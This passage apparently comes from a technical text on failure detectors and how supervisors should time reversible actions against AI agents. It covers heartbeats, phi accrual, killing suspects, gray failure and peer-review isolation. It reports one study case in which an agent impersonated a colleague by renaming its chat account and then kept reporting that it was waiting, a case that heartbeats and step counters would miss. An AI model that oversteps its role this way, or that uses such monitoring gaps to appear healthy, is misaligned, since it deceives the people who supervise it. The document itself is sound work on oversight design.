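A supervisor can avoid some false suspicions by getting evidence over a second path. SWIM, a protocol from 2002 for keeping track of which machines in a large group are running, does this systematically. Dadgar, Phillips and Currey (2017), in *Lifeguard*, describe its steps:

1. At regular intervals, each member picks another and sends it a ping, a short message that calls for an answer.
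2. If no answer comes in time, the member asks several others to ping the target and pass on any answer.
3. If the interval ends without an answer, the member marks the target as suspected and spreads the news through the group.
4. A target that hears of the suspicion can refute it by announcing that it is alive. If no refutation arrives before a further timeout, the group declares the target failed.

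The database supervisor could ask two helper machines near the agent to ping it. If either gets an answer, the agent was running a moment ago and the fault lies on the path between the supervisor and the agent. If neither does, the supervisor still cannot tell whether the agent has crashed, is slow, or is unreachable because a network fault has also cut off both helpers. Helpers that share the supervisor's network link add little information, since the same fault can cut off all of them.

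SWIM handles slow monitors badly because a refutation doesn't help if the member that holds the suspicion is too overloaded to read it. Dadgar and colleagues ran a group of 100 virtual machines and overloaded some of them. One overloaded machine was enough to cause false failure reports about healthy ones. With four overloaded, healthy machines reported other healthy machines as failed hundreds of times, because the slow machines' suspicions had spread.

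The remedy, Lifeguard, allows for the possibility that the member doing the probing is the slow one. Each member keeps a counter that rises when its probes fail or when it has to refute a suspicion about itself, and falls when a probe succeeds. As the counter rises, the member waits longer for answers, up to nine times the normal timeout. Helpers now also report when they get no answer from the target, so if a member hears nothing even from its helpers, the fault may well be in its own connection.

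Lifeguard also gives a target more time to refute a suspicion that nobody else shares. In a group of 100, on the most cautious setting tested, a member waits 60 seconds before declaring a failure. One independent suspicion cuts the wait to 35 seconds, two cut it to about 20, and three to 10. With all of Lifeguard's changes enabled, false reports fell by more than 98% in experiments, while the median time to detect a real fault stayed at about 12 seconds.

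*Revisiting Gossip Protocols* (2025) proposes a similar scheme for teams of AI agents, in which agents share suspicions about silent peers and readmit those that return. A supervisor with only one agent can still borrow an idea from Lifeguard and check, before it suspects the agent, whether messages from other sources have also stopped. That would point to a problem on the supervisor's side.

Even so, *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) points out that members of a SWIM group may have different membership lists at the same moment. One supervisor might therefore treat an agent as alive while another, who consulted a different member, treats it as dead.

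### Why a wrong suspicion need not do harm

Chandra and Toueg showed that a group can agree on a decision even with a detector that makes mistakes forever, as long as it is eventually strong and a majority of the group is healthy. Suppose the supervisor, the agent and a witness must agree on whether to keep or delete the old copy. They take turns as coordinator, and each round has four steps:

1. Every member sends the coordinator its current preference, with the number of the round in which it adopted it.
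2. The coordinator waits for two of the three preferences, picks the most recently adopted, and proposes it to everyone.
3. Each member waits until the proposal arrives or until it suspects the coordinator. If the proposal arrives, the member adopts it and confirms. If suspicion comes first, the member refuses.
4. The coordinator waits for two replies. If both are confirmations, the decision is final and the coordinator announces it. Otherwise the group moves on to the next round.

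Here, a suspicion only makes a member stop waiting and refuse. It cannot cause a decision, because a decision takes two confirmations. It cannot overturn a decision either, because any two majorities share a member, as in Dwork and colleagues' protocol. Every later coordinator therefore learns of the decided value, sees that it is the most recently adopted, and proposes it again.

If every member wrongly suspected every coordinator, the group would go through rounds forever without deciding, but it would never make two different decisions. A bad detector can therefore deprive the group of liveness but not safety.

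The majority provides the protection, not the detector. Chandra and Toueg also give an algorithm for detectors with weak accuracy, which needs no majority and works as long as one member survives. But two members that wrongly suspect each other can decide differently, like the supervisor and the agent whose messages took three hours. Larrea and colleagues showed that no complete detector can guarantee even weak accuracy under partial synchrony, so the safety of such an algorithm there depends on its timeouts.

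### What a suspicion may trigger

Most supervisors act alone and have no majority to protect them. They need a rule for what to do on suspicion, which follows from the results above:

1. Any detector that eventually suspects every crashed agent will, in some runs, also suspect a healthy one.
2. The supervisor has received the same messages in both cases, so it takes the same action in both.
3. Whatever action a suspicion triggers, the supervisor may therefore take it against a healthy agent.
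4. If the action then does permanent harm, late messages alone have caused a safety violation. A sound design must not allow that, since timing should affect only when work progresses.

So a suspicion may trigger only actions that the supervisor can take back if the agent turns out to be alive. For the migration, the rule sorts the options as follows:

| Action on suspicion | If the agent turns out to be healthy | Allowed? |
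|---|---|---|
| Alert a person | The person dismisses the alert | Yes |
| Give the agent no new tasks | The supervisor resumes giving them | Yes |
| Withhold approval for the deletion | The supervisor approves it later | Yes |
| Start a replacement on a separate copy of the data | The supervisor discards the replacement's work | Yes |
| Start a replacement on the same records | Two agents have overwritten each other's work | No |
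| Delete the half-finished new copy | The agent's work is gone | No |

The rule limits what the supervisor may do, but the actions it permits may not be enough. None of them stops a live agent that already has permission to delete the old copy.

Reversing an action also requires finding out that it was a mistake. Chandra and Toueg use the term repentance for the property that if a process detects that it has suspected a live process, it must eventually remove that process from its list of suspects. A supervisor that isolates an agent by blocking all of its traffic also blocks the heartbeats that would clear it, so a temporary measure becomes permanent. Isolation should cut off the agent's tools but let its reports through. *MeshHeal* (2026), a system for networks of AI agents that may get worse at their work without stopping, gives isolated agents a way to return. An isolated agent becomes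 eligible for a new test after every ten tasks, and the result goes to the same detector that isolated it.

### Making the suspicion true

If the agent has crashed, the rule can keep the supervisor from ever starting a replacement on the same records. The supervisor can avoid this by first causing the failure it suspects. It cuts the power to the agent's machine, kills its process or revokes its access to the database, and starts the replacement only after confirming that this has worked. Engineers call the first and bluntest method STONITH, short for "shoot the other node in the head".

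A supervisor that kills an agent it suspects no longer needs to infer from messages whether the agent is dead. The impossibility proof concerns that inference, so this approach does not contradict it. Chandra and Toueg describe an early example, the programming toolkit Isis, which expelled every suspected process from its groups and so effectively forced it to crash. The failure detector therefore never seemed wrong to the programs that used Isis.

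But declaring an agent dead is not enough; the system has to actually kill it. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, by default declares a machine unreachable after 40 seconds of silence and waits another 300 seconds before evicting the machine's programs. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* points out that a machine cut off from the network keeps running those programs during this time, while the control software counts them as dead. A replacement agent started during those five minutes could be running at the same time as the first one.

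#### Watchdogs

A supervisor cannot send a kill command over a broken network, but a timer on the agent's own machine can still stop the agent. In *Perfect failure detection in timed asynchronous systems*, Fetzer (2003) achieves perfect detection with a hardware watchdog, a device that crashes the computer unless software keeps resetting it. His two main assumptions are that every computer has such a watchdog and can measure a time interval with a known maximum error. *Enforcing Perfect Failure Detection*, an earlier conference paper on the same method, reports a working system built from off-the-shelf software and hardware.

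Suppose the agent's machine resets a 20-second watchdog only when a message from the supervisor arrives, and discards messages that took more than a second to arrive. The same condition applies as in the PADRE train controller, so if clocks drift by at most 1%, the supervisor must wait 21.41 seconds after its last message to be sure the machine is down, whatever has happened to the network. The supervisor can rely on this only if the agent does not restart automatically when the machine reboots.

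#### Falcon

Cutting off a whole machine is drastic if only one program on it has stopped. Leners, Wu and colleagues (2011) describe the underlying trade-off in *Detecting failures in distributed systems with the FALCON spy network*. A detector should be fast, never report a live process as dead, and cause little disruption, but any two of these are easy to achieve at the expense of the third. A long timeout makes detection slow. With a short one, the detector either risks reporting a live process as dead or causes disruption by killing processes at the slightest delay.

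The Falcon system improves the trade-off by looking inside the machine. It places monitoring modules, called spies, in four layers: the application, the operating system, the software that runs virtual machines, and the network switch. Each layer depends on the one below it, which can therefore observe and kill it. If a program has disappeared from the operating system's list of running processes, it is certainly dead, and Falcon reports this at once. If a spy only suspects a crash, it kills the layer it monitors, waits for confirmation and then reports the failure. Falcon tries to kill the smallest layer it can, and uses a long overall timeout for failures that the spies miss.

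For each of the common failures that Leners and colleagues injected, Falcon's median detection time was below 0.4 seconds. The ordinary detectors in the comparison used timeouts of about five to ten seconds. Certainty also simplified other software. A replicated service built on Falcon needed two copies instead of the usual protocol's three, because it didn't have to allow for false suspicions.

#### What force costs

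Falcon still killed healthy targets under two of the seven kinds of temporary strain that Leners and colleagues tested. When virtual machines competed for memory, it killed a whole guest operating system. When a flood of traffic hit the network, it disconnected an entire host in 4 of 15 runs. All of Falcon's death reports were true, but in these cases Falcon had caused the deaths.

Killing a healthy agent during the migration loses whatever it had not saved and may leave a table half copied. The supervisor now knows that the agent is dead but not how far it got, so it must inspect both databases before starting a replacement. The potential loss also affects how long the supervisor should wait before killing an agent. Chandra and Toueg observe that a system that kills its suspects must set its timeouts close to the worst delay it expects, whereas one that takes only reversible actions can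 set them close to the average. Isis, which killed its suspects, waited more than ten seconds at the time.

When the network is split, Falcon blocks until the network heals, because it cannot confirm a kill on a machine it cannot contact. Falcon also needs software installed at every layer, which is realistic in a company's own data centre. But an AI agent often uses a model that another company hosts, and the agent's supervisor cannot install software on that company's machines. The supervisor can still kill the program that carries out the agent's tool calls.

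Killing the agent also does not recall commands it has already sent. A deletion request may be waiting in the database's queue when the agent's machine loses power. Revoking the agent's access at the database is therefore better for this job, provided the database also rejects requests already in its queue. Revoking access disrupts a healthy agent less than killing it does, since the supervisor can restore the access later and the agent keeps its place in the work. It works only if the supervisor can reach the database and the agent has no other credentials.

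The rule about suspicion still applies to forced termination, because killing an agent is itself an action taken on suspicion. Killing a copying job is acceptable if the job can resume from a saved point. But if an agent is steering a vehicle or running a pump, cutting its power on a false suspicion could cause the accident the supervisor was trying to prevent.

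## How long to wait

A supervisor that takes only reversible actions on suspicion still has to decide how long to wait before taking them. Because the definitions of completeness and accuracy set no time limits, Chen, Toueg and Aguilera (2000), in *On the Quality of Service of Failure Detectors*, measured detectors by three lengths of time:

- Detection time runs from a crash to the moment when the detector starts to suspect the crashed process for good.
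- Mistake recurrence time runs from the start of one false suspicion to the start of the next.
- Mistake duration runs from the start of a false suspicion to its correction.

Measuring a detector's accuracy requires both the percentage of time it is right and how often it raises false alarms. A detector that is wrong for 4 minutes in every 16 and one that is wrong for 1 minute in every 4 are both right 75% of the time, but the second raises four times as many false alarms. Chen and colleagues point out that the number of alarms matters most when each one triggers substantial work, such as restarting a job. The percentage matters more for a program that only checks the agent's status occasionally.

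### Faster detection brings more false alarms

A supervisor that suspects the agent after 45 seconds of silence notices a crash sooner than one that waits 75 seconds, but it also makes more mistakes. Any silence that outlasts 75 seconds has already outlasted 45, so the supervisor with the shorter timeout makes every mistake the other makes, and also wrongly suspects a healthy agent that is silent for a minute. Défago, Urbán and colleagues (2005) proved this for thresholds in general in *Definition and Specification of Accrual Failure Detectors*. The average duration of mistakes is the only measure of them that a shorter timeout can improve, because many brief false suspicions pull the average down.

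Chen and colleagues worked out how steep the trade-off is. Their algorithm gives each heartbeat a fixed deadline, counted from when the sender was due to send it. The common alternative is a timer that restarts whenever a heartbeat arrives, but with that timer, a heartbeat that arrives unusually fast makes the next one look late.

Suppose the supervisor must detect a crash within 30 seconds, wrongly suspect one at most once a month on average, and correct such mistakes within a minute on average. The network loses 1% of heartbeats and delivers the rest in 0.02 seconds on average. Their method has the agent send a heartbeat every 9.97 seconds and sets a deadline 20.03 seconds after each is sent. By that deadline the agent has sent two more heartbeats, so the supervisor wrongly suspects a crash only if all three are lost or late. By their formula, that happens about once in 55 days. If the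 supervisor gives up one heartbeat earlier, it detects every crash within about 20 seconds, but it makes a mistake every 13 hours.

Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern on real machines in Sweden, Poland and Belgium that sent ten heartbeats a second. When detection could take up to 0.2 seconds, the best detector raised a false suspicion about every 21 seconds. With a limit of half a second, the best one raised one every three minutes, and with a limit of two seconds, every 80 minutes.

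### A degree of suspicion

With a single timeout, the supervisor has to use the same compromise for every action. Hayashibara, Défago and colleagues (2004), in *The φ Accrual Failure Detector*, proposed a detector that returns a number, φ (phi), which rises as the silence goes on:

φ = −log₁₀ P(t)

Here t is the time since the last heartbeat, and P(t) is the probability that a healthy sender's next heartbeat takes longer than t to arrive. φ is 1 when P(t) is 10%, 2 when it is 1%, and 3 when it is 0.1%. The detector estimates P(t) by fitting a normal distribution (a bell curve) to the gaps between recent heartbeats. If those gaps average 30 seconds with a standard deviation of 5 seconds, φ reaches 1 after 36 seconds of silence, 2 after 42 and 3 after 45. Apache Pekko, a toolkit for programs that run on many machines, uses the same formula in its *PhiAccrualFailureDetector* and lets the user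 set the threshold.

A graded output is useful because some precautions do more harm than others if the agent turns out to be healthy. Hayashibara and colleagues give the example of a master program that distributes jobs to workers. At a low level of suspicion, it stops sending new jobs to a silent worker. At a moderate level, it gives the worker's unfinished jobs to others, and at a high level it removes the worker from its list. The supervisor of the database migration could likewise hold back new tasks at φ = 1, alert a person at φ = 2 and suspend the agent's access to the database at φ = 3. With only one timeout, it would have to suspend access too early or alert the person too late.

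A high φ is still only a suspicion. Défago and colleagues proved that detectors of this kind, which they call accrual detectors, can solve exactly the same problems as eventually perfect detectors. In a partially synchronous system, even the number of seconds since the last heartbeat qualifies as a level of suspicion.

The weak point of φ is its assumption that the gaps between heartbeats follow a normal distribution. In the example above, one lost heartbeat leaves a gap of 60 seconds, six standard deviations above the average. That gives a φ of about 9, which corresponds to a probability of one in a billion, but on a network that loses 1% of heartbeats, such a gap occurs every 50 minutes on average.

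Hayashibara and colleagues saw this effect when they sent ten heartbeats a second from Switzerland to Japan for a week. The mistake rate dropped sharply as they raised the threshold from 8 to 12, because a single lost heartbeat no longer triggered a suspicion. According to the formula, a threshold of 8 should already have limited mistakes to one in a hundred million.

Défago and colleagues explain that delays and losses usually have different causes, so one distribution cannot model both. They describe another detector, κ (kappa), in which each overdue heartbeat adds an amount that grows from 0 to 1. When many heartbeats are missing, κ is close to the number missing.

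### An example with 30-second heartbeats

*Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, a proposal Gosmar and colleagues published in October 2026, also uses a rule based on missing heartbeats. Each agent declares a heartbeat interval of 1 to 300 seconds. If a server receives nothing from the agent for 2.5 intervals, it marks the agent as unreachable and notifies whoever is watching. This wait allows for one lost heartbeat and some variation in delay. Operators may be able to change the multiplier, but not to less than 2. Any later message from the agent removes the mark.

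With 30-second heartbeats, the server waits 75 seconds after the last one before marking the agent unreachable. Detection takes 75 seconds if the agent crashes just after a heartbeat, and about 45 seconds if it crashes just before the next one is due. Two lost heartbeats in a row leave a gap of 90 seconds, so the server wrongly marks a healthy agent as unreachable for about 15 seconds.

Suppose the network loses 1% of heartbeats, independently of one another. The chance of losing a given heartbeat and the next one is then 1 in 10,000. An agent sends 2,880 heartbeats a day, so this happens about 0.3 times a day per agent. A company with 1,000 agents would get nearly 300 false alarms a day, or one every five minutes, even though the status of each healthy agent is right 99.995% of the time. Waiting 3.5 intervals would cut the false alarms to about three a day but delay the detection of every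 real crash by 30 seconds.

#### Why bursts spoil the estimate

Real networks often lose messages in bursts. The link Hayashibara and colleagues studied lost 0.4% of its heartbeats, in 814 bursts, the longest of which lasted almost two minutes. With one heartbeat every 30 seconds, each of the three longest bursts would have removed at least two in a row, causing at least three false alarms in a week. The calculation for independent losses predicts 0.3.

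Bursts can also make false alarms rarer but longer. If the network still loses 1% of heartbeats, but always ten in a row, each agent causes about three false alarms a day, ten times the estimate. If it loses a thousand in a row, each agent causes one false alarm in five weeks, but the alarm lasts more than eight hours. The average loss rate is the same in both cases, so an operator who knows only the average can't predict the number of alarms or their length.

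Losses can also affect many agents at once. If all 1,000 report over one link, a two-minute outage makes every one unreachable.

Sotoma and Madeira (2003), in *Quality of Service of Failure Detectors in the Presence of Loss Bursts*, simulated detectors configured by Chen and colleagues' method, which assumes independent heartbeats. They kept the average loss at 1% but let losses come in bursts of up to 3, 7 or 12 heartbeats. False suspicions were more frequent than the target allowed in 6 of 15 cases and lasted too long in 9. Their own method, which accounts for burst length and sends heartbeats more often, missed the frequency target in 2 cases and the duration target in none. They made all burst lengths equally likely, which is rare in practice and probably exaggerates the problem.

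### Weighing the cost of each mistake

The three measures and φ don't determine the supervisor's timeout. *BALLAST* (2025), a paper on timeouts in a consensus protocol, notes that somebody still has to choose the threshold for an accrual detector. That choice should depend on how likely a failure is and how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

Let p be the chance that the agent fails at a given step, before the supervisor has waited at all. Let S(t) be the chance that a working agent is still silent after time t. A failed agent is certain to be silent, so by Bayes's rule the chance of failure, given the silence, is

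p / (p + (1 − p) × S(t))

Let C_false be the cost of stopping a healthy agent and C_miss the cost of leaving a failed one alone. If the chance of failure is q, stopping the agent costs (1 − q) × C_false on average, and leaving it alone costs q × C_miss. Stopping is therefore cheaper when q exceeds

C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

Suppose the migration agent sends a report after each step, and one step in a hundred ends in a crash, so p is 0.01. Of the steps that go well, 5% take longer than 60 seconds and 0.1% take longer than 300 seconds. After 60 seconds of silence, the chance that the agent has crashed is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.99 × 0.05), or 17%. After 300 seconds, it is 91%.

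| Silence | Chance of failure | If a missed failure costs 10 times as much as a false stop (threshold 9%) | If a false stop costs 4 times as much as a missed failure (threshold 80%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 17% | Stop | Wait |
| 300 seconds | 91% | Stop | Stop |

After one minute the agent is probably healthy, yet stopping it is the cheaper choice if a missed failure costs ten times as much.

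Défago and colleagues point out that wrongly aborting a task wastes all the computing time spent on it so far, so C_false grows as the task runs. Suppose a missed failure is as bad as losing ten hours of work, and the agent never saves its progress. The threshold is then 9% after one hour of work and 80% after forty. If the agent saves its progress every hour, C_false stays low and the supervisor can keep its timeout short.

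Unlike the rule, φ ignores p, because it is calculated from P(t), which is the same quantity as S(t). An agent that sends a heartbeat every 30 seconds and crashes once a month crashes in one interval out of 86,400. When its φ reaches 3, the chance that it has crashed is still only about 1%, so where crashes are this rare, most suspicions at that level are false. Hayashibara and colleagues describe a threshold of 3 as giving roughly a 0.1% chance of a mistake, but that figure is the share of gaps between a healthy agent's heartbeats that trigger a suspicion.

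If C_false is far larger than C_miss, the threshold is close to 100%. The chance of failure reaches 100% only when S(t) is zero, which only a synchronous system guarantees. For most irreversible actions, the threshold rule therefore gives the same result as the earlier rule about suspicion, that an agent should never take them because of silence. If missing a failure would be as disastrous as a false alarm, the threshold rule could recommend an irreversible action, but the earlier rule still forbids it.

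The calculation treats the choice as final, but the supervisor can often check again a minute later. When it can, it should weigh the harm a failed agent would do in that minute against the chance that a healthy agent reports in that time, which would avoid the harm of a false stop. If a copying job has crashed, waiting another minute does very little harm.

### When nobody knows the distribution

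The partial synchrony models of Dwork and colleagues don't provide S(t), because they limit delays but assign no probability to a silence of five minutes.

That is true, so no designer can use S(t) to prove that the old copy of the database is safe. But the supervisor needs S(t) only to time an action that it can reverse. If its estimate is wrong, it interrupts healthy agents too often or leaves crashed ones too long, which wastes time and money but does not lose the data. Estimating S(t) from the agent's past silences is reasonable for this purpose.

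The supervisor doesn't even need the whole distribution. Chen and colleagues show how to set a detector from the loss rate and the mean and variance of the delays alone. They use an inequality that holds for any quantity D with a finite mean E and a finite variance V:

Pr(D > t) ≤ V / (V + (t − E)²), for t greater than E

Suppose healthy steps take 20 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 20 seconds. Then at most 0.5% of them can take longer than 300 seconds, whatever the distribution. If p is 0.01, the chance that a step has failed is at least 67% if it is still unfinished after 300 seconds, and at least 80% after 420 seconds.

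#### What a heavy tail does

This method fails if the variance is infinite, as it can be when a distribution has a heavy tail. In such a distribution, very long silences are much more common than the ordinary ones would suggest. The table compares three possibilities that agree about the first minute, with 5% of healthy steps lasting longer than 60 seconds, and p is again 0.01:

| Healthy steps longer than a minute | S(t) at 300 seconds | Chance of failure at 300 seconds | Silence needed for 80% |
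|---|---|---|---|
| Thin tail (exponential, mean 20 seconds) | 0.0000003 | Over 99.99% | 2 minutes |
| The numbers used above | 0.001 | 91% | Less than 5 minutes |
| Heavy tail, S(t) = 3/t with t in seconds | 0.01 | 50% | 20 minutes |

With the thin tail, each extra minute of silence divides S(t) by 20. With the heavy tail, the supervisor has to double its wait just to halve S(t), so it learns less from each extra minute. If a missed failure is ten times as bad as a false stop, the supervisor stops the agent within the first minute with either tail. If a false stop is four times as bad as a missed failure, the right timeout is 2 minutes with the thin tail and 20 minutes with the heavy one.

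Past records are little help in estimating the tail, because long silences are rare. If none of 300 recorded steps took longer than five minutes, the true share of steps that do could still be as high as 1%, at the 95% confidence limit. A share of 1% would lower the chance that an agent silent for five minutes has failed from 91% to 50%. Any finite record also has a finite variance, so the supervisor can always calculate a variance to use in the inequality, even where the inequality does not hold.

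Wang and colleagues recorded a 24-hour run in which machines sent a heartbeat every 10 milliseconds, and 99.9% of the gaps between arrivals were shorter than 68 milliseconds. One gap lasted 219.7 seconds, although the machine had not crashed. This gap caused only one false suspicion, so it barely affected the mistake rate, but it accounted for most of the time during which the best detectors were wrong.

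*BALLAST* learns from results instead of estimating S(t). It treats the choice among a few timeout ranges as a bandit problem, in which a program tries the options and gradually favours those that have worked best. Its protocol can learn from every attempt to elect a leader. A supervisor whose agent crashes once a month would learn much more slowly, and it could safely experiment only with actions that do little harm when they are wrong.

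For some agents, waiting longer doesn't help. Suppose 1% of healthy steps pause for a human approval that takes hours, and the supervisor doesn't know about the requests. S(t) then stays at or above 0.01 for hours, and during that time the estimated chance that a silent agent has failed doesn't rise much above 50%. With a threshold of 80%, the supervisor would wait hours for a crashed agent. With a threshold of 9%, it would stop every agent that was waiting for approval.

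The supervisor then needs a different kind of evidence. In *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, an agent can report that a task is awaiting approval and keep sending heartbeats while it waits. It can also include a counter that rises with each completed step. The server marks the agent as stalled if the counter stops for longer than a limit set for that agent while it has a task on which it should be making progress. *ASP* recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main work loop, so that a blocked agent goes silent. However, a single step longer than 75 seconds can also make a healthy agent with 30-second heartbeats go silent, even on a perfect network.

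## Where AI agents break the timing assumptions

Steps of more than 75 seconds are ordinary for AI agents. Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, analysed 4,265 sessions in which 43 developers used the coding agents Claude Code and Codex for their own daily work. Durations varied enormously:

| | Median | 90th percentile | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stretch of model output | 5.7 seconds | 22 seconds | 1.4 minutes |
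| One tool call | 0.3 seconds | 14 seconds | 3.6 minutes |
| One user request, start to finish | 38 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Wait for the user's next message | 1.4 minutes | 21 minutes | 13.9 hours |
| Whole session | 5.1 minutes | 5.9 hours | 8.6 days |

The average session contained 101 tool calls, and about 4% of all calls took longer than a minute. If an agent sends heartbeats only between steps, a supervisor with a one-minute timeout would wrongly suspect that the agent had failed about four times in an average session.

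Besides limits on delay, the timing models assume that a running process keeps working and remembers the messages it has received. An AI agent may not do either.

### How long one step can take

An agent's step usually includes a call to a model on another company's hardware, so how long the step takes depends on how busy that hardware is. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same questions to hosted models once an hour for five days in July 2025, capping each answer at 512 tokens (words or word fragments). Llama-3.1-405B, called through Together AI, took between 6.50 and 449.89 seconds to respond. Response times varied far less for Google's Gemini-1.5-Pro, with a standard deviation of less than 4% of the average, compared with 37% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 135% for Llama-3.1-70B.

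These models are now obsolete, and the next call could take longer than the longest of the about 120 measured. The variation also depended on the caller's location. For Llama-3.1-70B, the standard deviation was 135% of the average from Wisconsin but 43% from South Carolina. In a separate three-day test, paying for priority cut GPT-4o's average from 9.39 to 5.08 seconds and made its delays less variable.

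Anwar and Keshvadi (2026), in *A Controlled Experimental Evaluation of Configuration and Cache Architecture*, traced one cause of such delays on hardware they controlled. They ran a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on a single graphics processor and sent it requests in the pattern of a team of agents. At less than half of the system's capacity, the median wait for the first token was 0.52 seconds, but 5% of requests waited longer than 12.5 seconds. The serving software, vLLM 0.6.3, processed each long prompt in one go, and other requests waited for it to finish. Splitting long prompts into chunks cut the 95th-percentile wait by a factor of 3.5. Newer versions do this by default where they can. A change of settings at the hosting company can thus make a supervisor's timeout too short or needlessly long.

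The same model can also differ in speed and reliability from one host to another. Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, studied hosted open-weight models in late 2025 and found that both depended on the provider and the time. They estimated that choosing among providers would have raised DeepSeek-V3.2's average output speed by about 90% over its developer's own service. Software that switches an agent to another provider during an outage should not keep the timeouts tuned for the old one.

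Other long steps occur when an agent summarizes its own history. A model can take into account only a limited amount of text, called its context, at once. When the context is nearly full, the surrounding software has the model replace the session's history with a summary. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) examined a day of records from a coding agent in commercial use and found 3,170 such summaries in 35,037 sessions. They took 156 seconds on average, and 1% took longer than 775 seconds. During that time, the agent does no work on its task that a supervisor could observe.

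A designer can limit how long each step takes by cancelling any step that runs too long. Cancelling a model call wastes some computing time and turns a slow step into a failed one. Cancelling a tool call is less reliable, because a database, for example, may still carry out a command after the agent has stopped waiting for the answer.

### Delays that arrive together

Chen and colleagues' method for setting timeouts assumes that heartbeat delays are independent of one another. Overload breaks this assumption because it slows everything that shares the hardware. When Anwar and Keshvadi sent more requests than their system could handle, the median wait rose to 45.5 seconds in ten-minute runs. The 95th percentile was 79 seconds, less than twice the median, because almost every request was late.

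They also showed how such a wait grows. If the system falls short of the incoming requests by a share d, a request that arrives at time t waits roughly

t × d / (1 − d)

In one of their tests, d was 4.4%. By this formula, a request waits 28 seconds after ten minutes of overload and almost three minutes after an hour. The formula overestimated their measured waits by a factor of 1.6 on average, because an agent waits for one answer before it sends the next request, which reduces the load. Even so, the delay has no limit while the overload lasts. A detector that lengthens its timeout by ten seconds after each mistake may keep making mistakes until the overload ends. Delays are then bounded again, so the model with a global stabilization time (GST) still fits.

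Overload also makes silence weaker evidence that an agent has failed. In the earlier example, where 5% of healthy steps took longer than a minute, the chance of a crash after a minute of silence was 17%. If half of all healthy steps take longer than a minute during an overload, the chance is only 2%. A supervisor that keeps using the figure for normal days will stop many healthy agents at once. It should check whether other agents that use the same model have also slowed down before it acts on one agent's silence.

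#### When the reviewer shares the agent's hardware

A reviewer that is itself a model may run on the same hardware as the agents whose actions it checks. The reviewer's requests are often short, but the agents' are very long. Zhu and colleagues found that in a typical agent step, the model processed about 120,000 input tokens and produced about 200.

Short requests can slow down sharply when they share a service with long ones. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* describes a test on a service that converts text into numerical form for search. A short query took 5.6 milliseconds when the service was otherwise idle, but 200 milliseconds when it had to queue behind large documents. In a test on a language model, the model generated its answer to a short request 80% more slowly while also serving two long requests. These delays are small in absolute terms, but they show that a reviewer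 can become slow because the agents are busy, which is when it has the most actions to check. A supervisor's health checks have the same problem if they go through the same queue.

#### How health checks and retries add load

Suppose ten machines serve a model, each at 92% of its capacity. One answers a health check late, and the supervising software takes it out of service. The other nine must now work at 102% of capacity, so their queues grow and they start to answer late too. If the software removes them for the same reason, it shuts down a service in which every machine was working. Restarting them also takes time. Anwar and Keshvadi measured the time from the order to restart until the system was ready as 136 seconds for vLLM and 157 seconds for SGLang, a rival program.

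Retries can prolong an overload after its cause has gone. Suppose a machine can complete 1.5 requests a second and normally receives one. A brief fault creates a queue that pushes waits above 60 seconds. If every client gives up after 60 seconds and resends its request once, the machine receives two requests a second. Because it also keeps processing the abandoned requests, the queue continues to grow after the fault ends. Retries also remove the relief that Anwar and Keshvadi observed, since clients no longer wait for one answer before sending another request. Longer pauses between retries and a limit on their number reduce this danger.

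### Agents that run without making progress

In Dwork and colleagues' model, a working process keeps taking steps, and those steps eventually complete the protocol. An AI agent, however, can keep taking steps without getting closer to finishing its task.

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renamed the chat account it was using to "Alex Turner", sent its question to somebody else, and waited. For the remaining 81 turns it reported that it was waiting for a reply, until the run ended after 22 minutes. Heartbeats would not have revealed the problem, because the agent's process was healthy and would have sent them on time. The counter in *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)*, which rises with each completed step, might not have revealed it either, because the agent completed a step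 each time it reported that it was waiting.

*ASP* recommends sending heartbeats from the agent's main loop. These heartbeats at least stop when the agent is blocked. If the surrounding software sends them on a separate timer, they keep arriving during a long tool call, but also when the model is stuck, so they show only that the surrounding software is running.

Checking the task's output is a better way to measure progress. In the database migration, the supervisor can count the records in the new database and compare a random sample with the originals. If the count stops rising for an hour, something is wrong, even if heartbeats still arrive regularly. This works only for tasks whose results someone can count or check along the way.

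#### Gray failure

In a gray failure, a component still answers health checks but no longer does its work properly. For an AI agent, possible causes include a faulty tool, outdated memory, an overfull context and a change to the underlying model. The agent still answers promptly and in the right format, so neither heartbeats nor timeouts detect the problem.

*MeshHeal* has agents judge each other's work instead. An agent's output goes through these steps:

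1. Another agent with the same skill scores the output from 0 to 1 three times, and the median counts.
2. If that score is 0.40 or lower, or the three scores differ widely, two reviewers score the output, exchange explanations and score it again. If their average is still 0.40 or lower, they write a replacement.
3. The system subtracts the agent's score from the recent average of healthy neighbours on the same kind of work. The difference is the agent's shortfall.
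4. It averages the last eight shortfalls and compares the result with the normal variation among the neighbours.

The comparison in the last step uses the number

z = (s − m) / max(m − q, 0.10)

Here s is the agent's average shortfall, m is the median of its healthy neighbours' average shortfalls, and q is their 25th percentile. Suppose s is 0.50, m is 0.02 and q is −0.05. The difference between m and q is 0.07, so the formula uses 0.10 instead, and z is 4.8. If z is 1.2 or more, two reviewers check everything the agent produces. If z is 2 or more twice in a row, the system isolates the agent.

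The main experiments used six agents and switched two of them to a much weaker model partway through. On a series of mathematics problems, *MeshHeal* isolated one after 8 tasks and the other after 12 on average, though the slowest detection took 22 tasks. After the experimenters restored the stronger model, each agent needed about 45 more tasks to return to normal duty. In separate tests where the two agents stayed on the weaker model, the system solved 83.9% of the tasks after the switch, while the best alternative solved 80.7% and used more than twice as many tokens.

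With one pair of models, a fixed score threshold isolated all four healthy agents, while comparing agents with their neighbours isolated none.

However, the faults in the main experiments were easy to spot. In an audit, reviewers scored healthy agents 0.89 on average and weakened ones 0.08. *MeshHeal* also detected both weakened agents in a test with a milder decline, but an agent that gets stuck produces no output to score. The method also needs healthy agents that do the same kind of work, and the supervisor of the migration has only one agent. Even where the method works, a delay of eight tasks is too long if the third task is an irreversible deletion. The review of each output before use is therefore more valuable for safety than the slower detector.

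### Instructions that drop out of the context

In the classical models, the recipient of a message generally keeps what it has learned. But an AI agent can receive an instruction, acknowledge it, follow it for an hour and then lose it when the surrounding software shortens its context.

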